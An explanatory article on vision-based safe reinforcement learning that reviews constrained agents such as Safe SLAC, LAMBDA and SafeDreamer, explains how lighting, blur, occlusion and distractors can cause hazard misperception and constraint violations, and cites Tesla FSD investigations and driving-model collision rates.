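# Image corruptions and visual distractors in vision-based safe reinforcement learning

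## Constrained agents that act from camera images

Vision-based safe reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn by trial and error, perceive their surroundings through a camera, and must respect a safety limit while they pursue a task. Reinforcement learning trains an agent to collect as much reward as it can, where reward is a number the environment returns after each action. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which the environment returns when the agent breaks a safety rule. A constrained agent learns to maximise reward while keeping its expected cumulative cost below a set limit. If the agent can perceive a danger only through camera images, anything that alters those images (dusk, a smeared lens, a new floor, a person walking past) can change how it behaves near that danger. Researchers have often measured how such changes affect reward but seldom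 how they affect cost, so conclusions about constrained agents are often inferred from agents that had no safety limit.

### A robot, a goal and some hazards

The usual example comes from OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a suite of simulated robot tasks. A small robot that can turn and drive moves around a flat arena with a goal area and several circles on the floor that mark hazards. The robot earns reward for moving towards the goal and more for entering it, after which the goal moves to a new random place. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) makes the hazards non-physical, so the robot can drive straight across them, and assigns a cost of 1 for each time step inside a hazard and 0 otherwise. An episode lasts 1,000 steps. The cost budget, meaning the highest expected cumulative cost per episode that the constraint allows, is 25 in the paper's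 experiments, so the robot may spend 2.5 per cent of its time in hazards on average. The simulator randomises the layout before every episode, so the robot can't memorise a safe route and has to perceive where the hazards are.

Why not just subtract a penalty from the reward and skip the second signal? Ray and colleagues object that nobody can work out the right penalty from the safety requirement beforehand. With too small a penalty the agent learns to drive through hazards, and with too large a one it may learn nothing. A designer who can say "no more than 25 steps" has a requirement that anyone can check, and the constrained problem takes it directly. Write π for the policy (the rule, here a neural network, that turns observations into actions), $r_t$ and $c_t$ for the reward and cost at step t, and d for the budget:

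$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le d$$

The limit applies to the average cost, so a robot can satisfy it while failing badly under a rare visual corruption. For example, if fog fills the arena in 5 per cent of training episodes, and the robot incurs a cost of 200 in each of those and 15 in each of the rest, its mean cost is 0.05 × 200 + 0.95 × 15 = 24.25. This is within a budget of 25, but the mean would rise to 200 if every episode were foggy.

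Safety and task performance conflict in Safety Gym. Ray and colleagues trained agents on all 18 of its constrained tasks, using both PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm that in this test optimised reward alone, and a constrained version of PPO. The constrained agents earned 24 per cent of the unconstrained agents' reward and exceeded the safety budget by 2.6 per cent as much. All of these agents used simulated lidar instead of a camera. Each lidar sensor registers objects of a single kind, so the agents received separate readings for hazards, whereas an agent with a camera has to learn which pixels show hazards.

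### The same problem seen through a camera

The camera version is called a constrained partially observable Markov decision process (CPOMDP), a constrained decision problem in which the agent receives observations but never the true state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (Hogewind, Simão and colleagues, 2022) uses this formulation. At each step, the environment is in a true state $s_t$, which for the robot includes its exact position and that of every hazard. The agent receives an image $x_t$ drawn from an observation function $X(s_t)$ and picks an action $a_t$. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward $r(s_t, a_t)$ and a cost $c(s_t, a_t)$. Only the policy's input has changed, since the objective and budget are the same as before and the reward and cost are still functions of $s_t$.

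A single image rarely determines the state. For example, a hazard behind the robot does not appear in the current image, even if it was visible a second ago. The best policy therefore depends on the whole history of images and actions, $\pi(a_t \mid x_{1:t}, a_{1:t-1})$. This history is too unwieldy to use directly, so practical agents compress it. An encoder network reduces each image to a few numbers, and the agent combines these with information kept from earlier steps to form a latent state, the compact vector on which the policy acts. Safe SLAC, built by Hogewind and colleagues, uses first-person colour images of 64 by 64 pixels.

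One of their tasks shows how much depends on that vector. The robot must push a box to the goal, but the box blocks the camera as the robot pushes it. Safe SLAC stayed within its budget but made little progress, as did LAMBDA, an earlier constrained agent that also works from pixels. Agents with lidar-style sensors earned much more reward. Hogewind and colleagues attribute the gap to the blocked view, which occurred under ordinary training conditions with no added image corruption.

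Safety Gym draws the goal in green, hazards in blue and fragile vases in cyan, and little else distinguishes them at a distance in a 64-pixel image. An encoder could easily learn to rely on colour, in which case training would not teach it to handle hazards of any other colour.

### The Lagrange multiplier

Most of the constrained agents discussed here learn by the Lagrangian method, which turns the constrained problem into one that ordinary reinforcement learning can handle. It introduces a Lagrange multiplier λ, a weight on cost that is never negative. With $J_R$ for expected total reward and $J_C$ for expected total cost, training looks for

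$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

and alternates between two moves. The first improves the policy with λ held still, so that the agent maximises reward minus λ times cost. If λ is 0.5, a short cut that spends ten steps in a hazard is worth taking only when it brings more than 5 units of extra reward. The second move adjusts λ itself:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - d)\big)$$

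where η is a small learning rate. If the robot averages a cost of 45 against a budget of 25, λ goes up and hazards become more expensive. If it averages 15, λ comes down and the robot can afford more risk. The final value has a meaning too: as *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) notes, a high λ at the optimum means that the agent gives up a lot of reward to reduce that cost.

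The second move needs a value for $J_C$. One possible source is a cost critic, a network that estimates the future cost of an action in the current situation. Hogewind and colleagues tried this and found the critic's estimates biased enough to prevent the agent from learning a safe policy, so they used the real cost of each training episode instead. The result still depended on η, the learning rate of λ. On a task with a four-legged robot, Safe SLAC ended slightly over budget until they tripled this rate, which lowered both cost and reward.

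λ also tends to oscillate. It keeps rising while cost is over budget, overshoots, makes the agent too cautious, and then falls too far. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, traced violations during training to these oscillations and damped them with terms that respond to the current size of the excess and its rate of change. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that also estimates and compensates for disturbances, and treats the two earlier updates as special cases.

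This feedback operates only during training. Afterward, λ normally stays fixed, and the finished policy network does not contain it. λ weighted one term of the training loss, so it affects the policy only through the network's learned weights. Hogewind and colleagues likewise excluded their evaluation episodes from all learning, including the adjustment of λ. So if the robot's cost triples on its first foggy day, nothing increases the penalty on hazards in response. Someone could keep training the agent during deployment, but they would need to measure cost with something other than the fogged camera.

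There is direct evidence, from a setting without cameras, that satisfying a constraint in training does not guarantee satisfying it elsewhere. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) tested eight safe algorithms on simulated diabetes management. Policies that met their constraints in training frequently broke safety requirements on patients they had not trained on. This finding carries over to visual changes by analogy at best, because the patients' bodies differed, while a visual change alters only the image and not how the world behaves.

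### True cost and perceived cost

The benchmarks compute cost from the simulator's true state, not from camera images. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents a successor to Safety Gym with more realistic scenes for agents that work from images alone. According to its documentation, when the robot's distance from a hazard's centre is no greater than the hazard's size, the cost is a constant multiplied by (size − distance), so it is zero at the rim and greatest at the centre. Safety Gym used a flat cost of 1 per time step in a hazard, so a cost budget of 25 allowed 25 such steps, which is no longer the case in Safety-Gymnasium.

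A corrupted image therefore changes the agent's latent state but not how Safety Gym computes the cost. Suppose a hazard lies between the robot and the goal. In good light, the latent state encodes the hazard, and the policy steers around it. If the light is too dim to distinguish the hazard's blue circle from the floor, the latent state is nearly the same as for clear floor, and the policy drives straight on. If the crossing takes 30 steps, Safety Gym records a true cost of 30, while the perceived cost, which is whatever a cost critic would predict from that latent state, is close to zero.

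The robot receives no signal that would correct its mistake as it crosses the hazard. The hazard is non-physical, so the robot senses no impact. The policy does not receive the cost either, because Safety Gym returns it separately from the observation for the training algorithm to use. During training, the cost of 30 would have raised λ and updated the critic's estimates for dark floors. After training, it is only logged for the experimenter.

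The robot can also make the opposite mistake. If glare produces a bluish patch on bare floor, the robot may detour around a hazard that does not exist. The detour loses time and reward but does not count toward the limit set by the safety constraint.

Some recent work uses a vision-language model, a network that interprets images and text together, in the safety signal. *ShieldVLA* (2026) compares simple collision indicators with costs that such a model assigns from a rubric. If the training cost comes from an image, a bad image could distort both the cost and the agent's estimate of the state, and λ would then be updated using the wrong cost. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), a vision-language model scores rendered images, but the policy acts on a vector of measurements and the environment still reports its own cost. Blurring the images would affect the score but not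 the policy's input.

### Kinds of visual change

Three kinds of non-adversarial change can disturb a camera-based agent. An image corruption degrades the image signal, as when a raindrop on the lens blurs half the frame. A visual distractor is visible content that does not affect reward, cost or dynamics, such as a video playing on the arena wall. An appearance shift changes how relevant objects or the scene look, as when someone repaints the hazards from blue to orange.

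These categories sometimes overlap. The first level of Safety Gym's goal task has a single vase, and the robot is not penalized for hitting it. That makes the vase nearly a distractor, but it is a solid block that can get in the robot's way, so it still affects the dynamics. A distractor that drifts in front of a hazard also hides it, just as a blocked lens would. The distinction is still useful because different kinds of change call for different responses, such as ignoring the video on the wall, which the agent should do, while still attending to the orange circle, which it must not ignore.

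Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Observational Perturbations*, analyse an adversary that, like fog, alters the agent's input but not the true state or the cost rule. Unlike fog, the adversary searches within a small distance ε of the true observation for the input that maximises either the agent's cost or its reward. Given a large enough ε, the reward-maximising attack causes constraint violations while task performance looks healthy, because any policy that earns more than the best safe policy must by definition break the constraint.

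Their theory limits the damage from altering the observation in a single state s. The expected cost rises by at most

$$2L\epsilon\left(p_s C_m + \frac{\gamma C_m}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

where L measures how sharply the policy's actions can change with its input, $p_s$ is the highest probability of entering an unsafe state from s in one step, $C_m$ is the largest possible cost per step, and γ is the factor by which the calculation discounts later costs. For natural changes the bound offers little comfort. Dimmer light moves nearly every pixel, which makes ε large and the bound too loose to be of use. Results on attacks don't transfer well in the other direction either, because an agent that succumbs to a worst-case perturbation may cope perfectly well with ordinary rain.

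One result from Liu and colleagues does matter for undirected changes. They prove that when breaking the rule earns more reward, the optimal policy's expected cost (in a slightly enlarged class of policies) exactly equals the budget, since a policy with unused budget could earn more reward by using it. A well-optimised constrained agent therefore has no margin, and any visual change that raises its cost puts it over budget. In practice, agents differ in how much of the budget they use. Hogewind and colleagues report that LAMBDA, which plans with pessimistic cost estimates, finishes under budget, and that Safe SLAC earns more reward by using more of the budget. LAMBDA plausibly has more room for perceptual error, though this is inferred from costs measured on clean images.

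### Loss of task success and rise in cost

Liu and colleagues score an attack by how much it raises cost and by how it changes reward, and the same two measurements suit rain and repainted floors. Run the finished policy on clean images and again on altered ones, with the same tasks and the same true cost rule:

$$\text{rise in cost} = J_C^{\text{altered}} - J_C^{\text{clean}}, \qquad \text{loss of task success} = J_R^{\text{clean}} - J_R^{\text{altered}}$$

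Some experiments replace $J_R$ with the share of episodes in which the agent completes its task. Task performance and cost can each mislead when reported alone. A robot that no longer recognises hazards but still finds the goal may lose no reward, or even gain some by driving straight, while its cost rises. A robot that freezes in the dark outside any hazard has zero cost but doesn't complete its task. Ray and colleagues rank every agent that breaks the constraint below every agent that keeps it, whatever their rewards. Under that rule, the size of a rise in cost matters less than the cost before the rise. With a budget of 25, an agent whose cost rises from 10 to 24 is still within its limit, but one whose cost rises from 20 to 34 exceeds it.

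## How pixel-based safe agents learn to recognise hazards

An agent that learns from pixels receives images, rewards and, on occasional time steps, a cost, but no hazard labels. During training, it must learn to connect that cost with what the hazard looks like, such as a patch of blue in a 64-pixel image. Most designs do this with a world model, which learns to predict the next latent state, the reward and the cost. They differ mainly in how they use the cost prediction.

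### One frame, from camera to action

Safe SLAC, the agent by Hogewind and colleagues, is a good example because it has relatively few parts. Each frame is 64 by 64 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 12,288 numbers in total. A convolutional network condenses these into a short list of features. The agent combines the features with its previous latent state and its last action to get a new latent state of 232 numbers. The policy turns this state into an action, which the robot carries out twice before the next frame arrives.

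Nothing else has to run at deployment. In training, several more networks read the same latent state. A decoder redraws the image, a reward head predicts the reward, and a cost head predicts whether the step carries a cost. Two critics estimate future reward and future cost. The encoder learns by minimising

$$\sum_t \Big[-\log p(x_{t+1}\mid z_{t+1}) - \log p(r_{t+1}\mid z_{t+1}) - \log p(c_{t+1}\mid z_{t+1}) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z_{t+1}\mid x_{t+1},z_t,a_t)\,\|\,p(z_{t+1}\mid z_t,a_t)\big)\Big]$$

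where z is the latent state. The first three terms are the errors in the image, the reward and the cost. The last is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It compares the latent state inferred with the new image to the one the model expected without it, which pushes the latent state to be predictable. So the latent state has to retain whatever helps to redraw the frame, plus the reward, plus a yes-or-no answer about cost.

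The cost critic $Q^c$ works from the latent state and minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(Q^c(z_t,a_t)-\big(c_t+\gamma_c\,Q^c(z_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big)\Big)^2$$

with a discount $\gamma_c$ of 0.995, so a cost 100 decisions ahead still counts for about 61 per cent of its value. The policy then maximises the reward critic's estimate minus λ times the cost critic's, with a bonus for varied actions.

Hogewind and colleagues update the encoder only on the first of these losses, so the cost critic and λ affect it only indirectly, because a more cautious policy collects different images. Doubling λ makes the policy more averse to hazards that the latent state already encodes, but it doesn't directly improve the encoder's ability to detect the ones it misses. The other world-model agents described here separate encoder and policy training in the same way.

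On clean images, Safe SLAC stays within the budget of 25 on all of Safety Gym's six standard tasks except the one with the four-legged robot. On PointGoal2, a goal task crowded with hazards, it needed about 40 per cent more experience than LAMBDA to earn the same reward and then kept improving. Hogewind and colleagues also tried giving the policy a short history of recent observations and actions instead of the latent state. Both versions were safe, but the one with the latent state earned more reward.

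### Earlier designs

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, split the agent into two policies. A task policy pursues reward and ignores safety, while a recovery policy steers back towards safe situations. A critic decides which of them acts. It estimates the discounted probability of a future violation,

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(x_t,a_t)=c_t+(1-c_t)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{risk}}(x_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big]$$

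and training minimises the squared gap between the two sides. Whenever the task policy proposes an action whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead. What the critic has to extract from an image is narrow: how likely a violation is after this action. Thananjeyan and colleagues report that Recovery RL traded violations against task successes 2 to 20 times more efficiently than the next best method in simulation, and 3 times more efficiently on a physical robot that avoided obstacles using images from an overhead camera.

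*LS3* (Wilcox, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) moved the safety check into a latent space of 32 numbers. It first trains an encoder to reconstruct images, with random crops applied to the encoder's inputs, and then trains separate networks on the encoder's output. One classifier predicts constraint violations. Another recognises a "safe set" of states from which the robot has previously finished the task. Its training target is the larger of the state's label (1 if it belongs to the set, 0 if not) and a discounted copy of the prediction for the next state. At every step, the agent simulates candidate action sequences in latent space and rejects those that would probably violate a constraint or end outside the safe set. In the algorithm as listed in the paper, the encoder gets no further updates, so it retains an obstacle only because the obstacle takes up pixels that the encoder was trained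 to reconstruct.

LS3's safety results were mixed. Its violation rate during training was 10.2 per cent on a simulated reaching task, compared with 14.2 per cent for the best other method. On a block-pushing task, its rate was 10.7 per cent, compared with 3.3 per cent for another method. That method completed the task 42.5 per cent of the time, while LS3 completed it 64.8 per cent of the time. Wilcox and colleagues think the other method violated constraints less often because it spent less time near them.

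Safe SLAC extends SLAC, an agent with no safety constraint, but Hogewind and colleagues name LAMBDA as the method most closely related to theirs. As, Usmanova and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models*, gave LAMBDA a world model that learns from images, rewards and costs, with a binary classifier for the cost. LAMBDA draws five versions of this model from a distribution over its weights, imagines 15-step sequences in each, and keeps the largest of the five cost estimates. The policy minimises the negative of its imagined return plus a penalty,

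$$\lambda\,(J_C-d)+\frac{\mu}{2}\,(J_C-d)^2$$

where μ grows during training. (The penalty becomes a constant when cost is far enough below the budget.)

LAMBDA averaged a cost of 16.3 across the six tasks against a budget of 25, but the gap below the budget varied by task. It finished at 9.1 on PointGoal2 and between 21.4 and 23.1 on three of the other tasks. If its pessimism leaves a margin for perceptual error, that margin is under 2 units on the car-driving task, or fewer than two extra time steps in a hazard per episode.

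### A barrier in latent space

A limit on total cost barely constrains any single step. For Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *State-Wise Safe Reinforcement Learning with Pixel Observations*, this is the main fault of the usual formulation, and they borrow a remedy from control theory. A barrier function assigns positive numbers to safe states and negative numbers to unsafe ones, and restricts how fast the number may fall. Their world model learns from much the same four errors as Safe SLAC's, with squared error for the image, the reward and a safety label $\kappa_t$ that is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 otherwise:

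$$\mathcal{L}_m=\sum_t\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(z_t\,\|\,E(x_t)\big)+(\hat r_t-r_t)^2+(\hat\kappa_t-\kappa_t)^2+\|\hat x_t-x_t\|^2\Big]$$

where $E(x_t)$ is the encoder's output. On top of this latent space they train a network B to satisfy

$$B(z_{\text{safe}})>0,\qquad B(z_{\text{unsafe}})<0,\qquad B(z_{t+1})-B(z_t)+\alpha\big(B(z_{t+1})\big)>0$$

where α is an increasing function that is zero at zero. Take α(b) = 0.5b as an example. If B drops from 1.0 to 0.8 in one step, the third expression is 0.8 − 1.0 + 0.4 = 0.2, which is allowed. If it drops to 0.6, the expression is −0.1, and the agent has approached the hazard too fast. Training penalises each condition by the amount it falls short of a small margin η, so an unsafe state contributes max(0, η + B). The policy loss is the negative of expected return plus a weighted sum of the three penalties, and has no Lagrange multiplier.

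The barrier, B, relies on the world model's safety predictor to identify unsafe latent states. If the predictor misclassifies a hazard as floor, B learns a positive value there. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that their model may fail to separate safe from unsafe images and that violations can follow. The barrier penalties update only B and the policy, so they do not improve the encoder. At deployment, the policy acts without B.

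In Zhan and colleagues' learning curves, their agent had a lower evaluation cost than LAMBDA and Safe SLAC on all six tasks, and accumulated less cost during training on all but PointGoal2. These lower costs are weak evidence of better hazard perception, because some of the difference may come from the objective. Zhan and colleagues push violations towards zero, whereas the standard cost budget for the other two agents is 25.

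### SafeDreamer: planning or a trained policy

Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, add a cost head to DreamerV3, a general-purpose world-model agent with no safety constraint. The model loss is

$$\sum_t\Big[0.1\,\mathrm{KL}\big(z_t\,\|\,\mathrm{sg}(\hat z_t)\big)+0.5\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{sg}(z_t)\,\|\,\hat z_t\big)-\ln p(x_t\mid h_t,z_t)-\ln p(r_t\mid h_t,z_t)-\ln p(c_t\mid h_t,z_t)\Big]$$

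where $h_t$ is a memory of earlier steps, $\hat z_t$ is the model's prediction of $z_t$ from that memory, and sg(·) tells the optimiser to hold a quantity fixed. The image, reward and cost terms all have a coefficient of 1. The latent state therefore has the same job as in Safe SLAC, but Huang and colleagues use it in three different ways.

The first version, OSRP (online safety-reward planning), chooses each action by planning with the world model rather than following a fixed policy. At each decision, it draws 500 sequences of 15 actions and runs them through the model. It estimates an episode's cost from each sequence by multiplying the average predicted cost per step by the episode length. Among the sequences that fall under the budget, it selects those with the highest predicted reward. If too few fall under the budget, it selects those with the lowest predicted cost instead. It then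 samples new sequences around the selected ones and repeats this process for six rounds before executing the first action of the result.

A 15-step plan can't account for a hazard 20 steps away. OSRP-Lag therefore ranks the safe sequences by reward minus λ times a longer-term cost, which a cost critic helps to estimate. Unlike most Lagrangian agents, it uses λ to choose actions at deployment, although the value of λ still comes from the costs of training episodes. BSRP-Lag (B for background) uses imagined sequences only during training, where it trains a policy on 15-step sequences with a penalty like LAMBDA's. At deployment, it goes from latent state to action in one pass, as Safe SLAC does.

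Neither planning nor BSRP-Lag was better on every task. Planning earned more reward on a task with moving obstacles, but on the box-pushing task BSRP-Lag learned to push the box quickly by wedging the robot's head into a gap in it, a strategy the planners had difficulty finding. On PointGoal2, OSRP-Lag was more cautious than OSRP.

Huang and colleagues set the cost budget at 2 instead of the usual 25, both for their own agents and for the agents they compared them with. Across five image-based tasks, BSRP-Lag roughly matched LAMBDA's reward with 94.3 per cent less cost. On a simulated racetrack, its average cost was 0.43, while unconstrained DreamerV3 had a cost of 56.36 and earned about a quarter more reward. On the Safety-Gymnasium tasks, the agents had forward and rear camera views, so their costs aren't directly comparable with those As and colleagues measured from a single view.

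The budget is 2 rather than zero because the cost head outputs a small positive number even in a perfectly safe state, so with a budget of zero the planner might reject every sequence. With an episode length of 1,000 (and ignoring discounting), a budget of 2 allows an average predicted cost of 0.002 per step. A visual change that added slightly more than this to every prediction would make all 500 sequences fail the test, and the planner would fall back on minimising cost. If a hazard is missing from both the current latent state and the memory, it is likely to be missing from the imagined futures as well, and dangerous sequences would pass the cost test. Both failures are inferred from the design, and Huang and colleagues did not test for them.

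*VLM-SAFE* (2025) takes the same approach. It also uses DreamerV3, with bird's-eye images of traffic and a recorded dataset, to generate imagined driving sequences together with safety estimates.

### Small hazards in the image loss

All of these world models learn partly by reconstructing the image, and the image term sums the errors over all pixels. An 8-by-8-pixel hazard covers 64 of the 4,096 pixels in a frame, or 1.6 per cent. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the hazard differs from the floor by 0.5. A decoder that paints plain floor over the hazard makes a total squared error of 64 × 0.25 = 16. An error of only 0.063 on each of the other 4,032 pixels gives the same total, so the image term penalises making the floor slightly too dark as much as omitting the hazard. At twice the distance, the hazard covers at most a quarter of the area, and omitting it adds correspondingly less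 error.

This argument gives a reason why encoders might drop hazards, but it doesn't show that they do. Zhan and colleagues' published reconstructions look much like the original frames. Given 25 frames, SafeDreamer's model could predict the next 45 from the actions alone, including how the robot would move past obstacles. A hazard in a strong, uniform colour on a plain floor takes little information to encode, so training may put little pressure on the encoder to leave it out.

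There is some evidence that capacity matters, however. When Huang and colleagues varied the size of the latent state on PointGoal2, larger states reduced cost more, which they attribute to the effect of perception on the cost model. But when they removed the reconstruction loss on an easier task, the cost did not fall at all. So the reconstruction loss, which weights objects by area, still seems to supply most of what the cost head needs, at least in this agent.

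A milder option is to reduce the weight of the image term. Hogewind and colleagues got better results by assuming a large variance, 0.4, in the image prediction. A Gaussian model divides the squared pixel error by twice the variance, so a larger variance reduces the weight of pixels relative to reward and cost. They chose it for a different reason, that successive frames differ a lot in these tasks. Other methods shape the latent state by outcomes, such as bisimulation metrics, which place situations with similar consequences close together, and feasibility-consistent learning, which trains the latent state to predict whether the agent can remain safe.

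### Rare cost labels

The image term gives little weight to small objects. The cost head should compensate for this, since its loss is the same whether the hazard fills 60 pixels or 600. However, the cost head is hard to train because almost every label is zero. If 2 per cent of steps have a cost, a head that always predicts zero is right 98 per cent of the time.

The loss shows the problem more precisely. A head that ignores the image and outputs a probability of 0.02 at every step has an average cross-entropy of

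$$-0.02\ln 0.02-0.98\ln 0.98\approx 0.098$$

A perfect head would have a loss of 0, so learning to recognise hazards can lower the loss by at most 0.098 per step. With equal numbers of safe and unsafe steps, it could lower the loss by up to 0.693. The reward head has richer data. The robot earns reward for moving towards the goal, so most steps carry some information about where the goal is.

Good behaviour makes the shortage worse. When each violation costs 1, an agent exactly on a budget of 25 in 1,000 steps produces 2.5 per cent unsafe labels, and one on SafeDreamer's budget of 2 produces 0.2 per cent. Older, clumsier episodes in the training data soften the decline. As and colleagues observed the imbalance growing as LAMBDA trained, and responded by giving unsafe steps a higher weight w in the classifier's loss:

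$$-\,w\,c\,\ln\hat c-(1-c)\ln(1-\hat c)$$

If 2 per cent of steps are unsafe, w = 49 makes the two classes count equally. Huang and colleagues tried several weights and found that a higher one could help reduce cost, but they advise tuning it for each environment. Heavy weighting also inflates the predicted risk. With w = 49, a state with a true 2 per cent chance of cost gets a predicted probability of 0.5, which could make a planner avoid places that are nearly always safe.

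Recovery RL and LS3 reduce the shortage of unsafe examples by training the networks on a recorded dataset before the agent starts exploring. The dataset includes constraint violations, some of which people can collect deliberately under supervision. Recovery RL's critic also spreads each label back to earlier states. If $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ is 0.9, a state that is certain to lead to a violation three steps later has a target of 0.73 instead of zero. SafeVLA and ShieldVLA build on pretrained vision-language models, which have already learned from other data what objects look like.

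These two weaknesses make each other worse. When cost labels are rare, the encoder depends on the image term to learn about hazards, but the image term gives small hazards little weight. This can happen without any corrupted frames. If an encoder has come to rely on a hazard's colour alone, a low cost on clean images would not reveal it.

### What the evaluations varied

Hogewind, As, Zhan, Huang and their colleagues all evaluated their agents without adding corruptions, distractors or appearance shifts to the images. The main experiments on LS3 didn't add any either, and its random crops were meant to improve the representation for planning. The main comparisons for Recovery RL are with other algorithms on the same tasks. In Safety Gym, the layout is what changes between episodes, so the results there show that the agents can find familiar-looking hazards in new places.

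Some of SafeDreamer's additional experiments varied the scenery a little. In a top-down car-racing game, the track changed from episode to episode, and BSRP-Lag kept its average cost for skidding at 0.04. In a driving simulator, it reached its destination in all ten tests, but Huang and colleagues trained and tested it on the same road, with other vehicles in random positions. Its input also included numerical measurements in addition to the camera view.

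The closest thing to a visual manipulation is an experiment in which As and colleagues made the box in the box-pushing task partly transparent, so that it no longer hid the goal. LAMBDA then learned the task and stayed within its budget. Because the box was transparent throughout training, the experiment tests what the agent can learn from a clearer view. Measuring its sensitivity to appearance would require training with one box and testing with the other.

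## How lighting, texture, occlusion, blur and irrelevant objects lead to violations

*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a visual change as a shift in how the true state produces observations, separate from shifts in the dynamics or the reward. Such a change can raise cost only by changing the agent's actions, usually because the agent's latent state misrepresents a hazard. The latent state may omit the hazard, misplace it, represent it as something harmless, or include a hazard that doesn't exist.

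### Four perceptual errors

An agent that misses a hazard stays on its route and incurs a cost for every step it spends inside the hazard. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, is investigating crashes that seem to involve a similar error. In March 2026 it widened an inquiry to 3.2 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving (FSD), a camera-based driver-assistance system. According to Malay Mail's *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (2026), NHTSA had reports of nine incidents, one fatal, that may be tied to glare, dust or other causes of poor visibility. In many of the crashes it reviewed, FSD "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle in its path".

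These crashes show what a missed hazard can lead to, but not how often such crashes happen. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes NHTSA's view that gaps in Tesla's data may have caused under-reporting. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the defect under investigation is that FSD may not notice that its view is degraded and warn the driver. The agency was still collecting information in July, according to its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). FSD is also not a constrained agent, and its driver is supposed to intervene.

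Putting a hazard in the wrong place can cause nearly as many violations as failing to detect it. In an invented example, a hazard has a radius of 20 cm, and a robot moving 2 cm per step plans to pass 30 cm to the right of the hazard's centre. If the latent state puts the hazard 20 cm too far to the left, the robot passes 10 cm from the true centre and spends about 17 steps inside the hazard. If it had failed to detect the hazard and driven through the middle, it would have spent 20 steps inside. The difference is larger under Safety-Gymnasium's cost, which increases towards the centre. The misplaced hazard would incur a little over half the total cost of the undetected one.

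Camera delay also makes hazards appear in the wrong place. Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025), in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, simulated a lagging camera by reusing old frames for several steps. When a robot moves 2 cm per step toward a hazard straight ahead, a frame that is ten steps old shows the hazard 20 cm farther away than it is, so the robot turns too late.

When an agent mistakes a hazard for something harmless, the latent state contains an object in the right place but lacks the features the cost critic uses to predict cost. If the hazard looks like a mark on the floor, the robot drives across it. If yellowish light makes a blue hazard look like the green goal, the robot may cross the arena to reach it. It gets no reward there, and the real goal doesn't move, so the robot might stay in the hazard and use up a cost budget of 25 in 25 steps. This is inferred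 from the rules of the task, not measured.

A false hazard often only slows the agent down. Tesla drivers reported "phantom braking", in which the car suddenly slowed on the highway with no vehicle ahead. *Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds* (2026) puts these slowdowns at 10 to 20 mph. Complaints increased after Tesla switched from radar and cameras to cameras alone in 2021, but they also increased after a recall announcement, so publicity may account for some of them. Mint's *US auto-safety regulator closes Tesla 'phantom braking' probe into 6.95 lakh vehicles* (2026) reports that NHTSA found a low demonstrated safety risk, partly because the cars generally stayed in their lanes.

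A full stop on a fast road can be dangerous. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* describes two cars that had stopped on freeways before the impacts, though they may have stopped for reasons other than a false hazard.

A false hazard can also cause the agent to enter a real one. For example, suppose there is a clear gap between two real hazards, but the latent state encodes a reflection as a third hazard filling the gap. The cost critic predicts 10 steps of cost for driving through the gap and 4 for clipping the edge of a real hazard. If both routes earn the same reward, a policy that has learned to avoid cost will clip the edge. It then incurs 4 steps of real cost, when driving through the gap would have incurred none. If the critic predicts high cost for every route, the agent may stop, which incurs no cost but makes no progress.

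### Collision rates in driving models

Most measurements of these effects come from driving models with no cost budget. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (Fang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them on nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives. The model plans the next three seconds from each recorded moment, and the collision rate is the percentage of plans that would hit something. The recorded car doesn't follow the plan, so one bad decision can't lead to another.

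The table gives collision rates in per cent for five of the models, all at severity 5, the strongest setting. It leaves out the sixth, whose noise test used a different baseline. The last column shows results for motion blur combined with a 1 m error in the car's position and a 2-degree error in its heading.

| Model | Clean | Brightness | Fog | Snow | Noise | Blur and position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
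| ST-P3 | 1.61 | 2.42 | 5.38 | 6.58 | 5.13 | 3.08 |
| UniAD | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 1.30 |
| DistillDrive | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.77 |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| CoIRL-AD | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

Every corruption raised every model's collision rate, but the ranking of corruptions differed between models. Snow was the worst for three models, while blur combined with position error was the worst for the other two but barely affected CoIRL-AD. The rates are so low that a few frames can change them, so small differences between them mean little.

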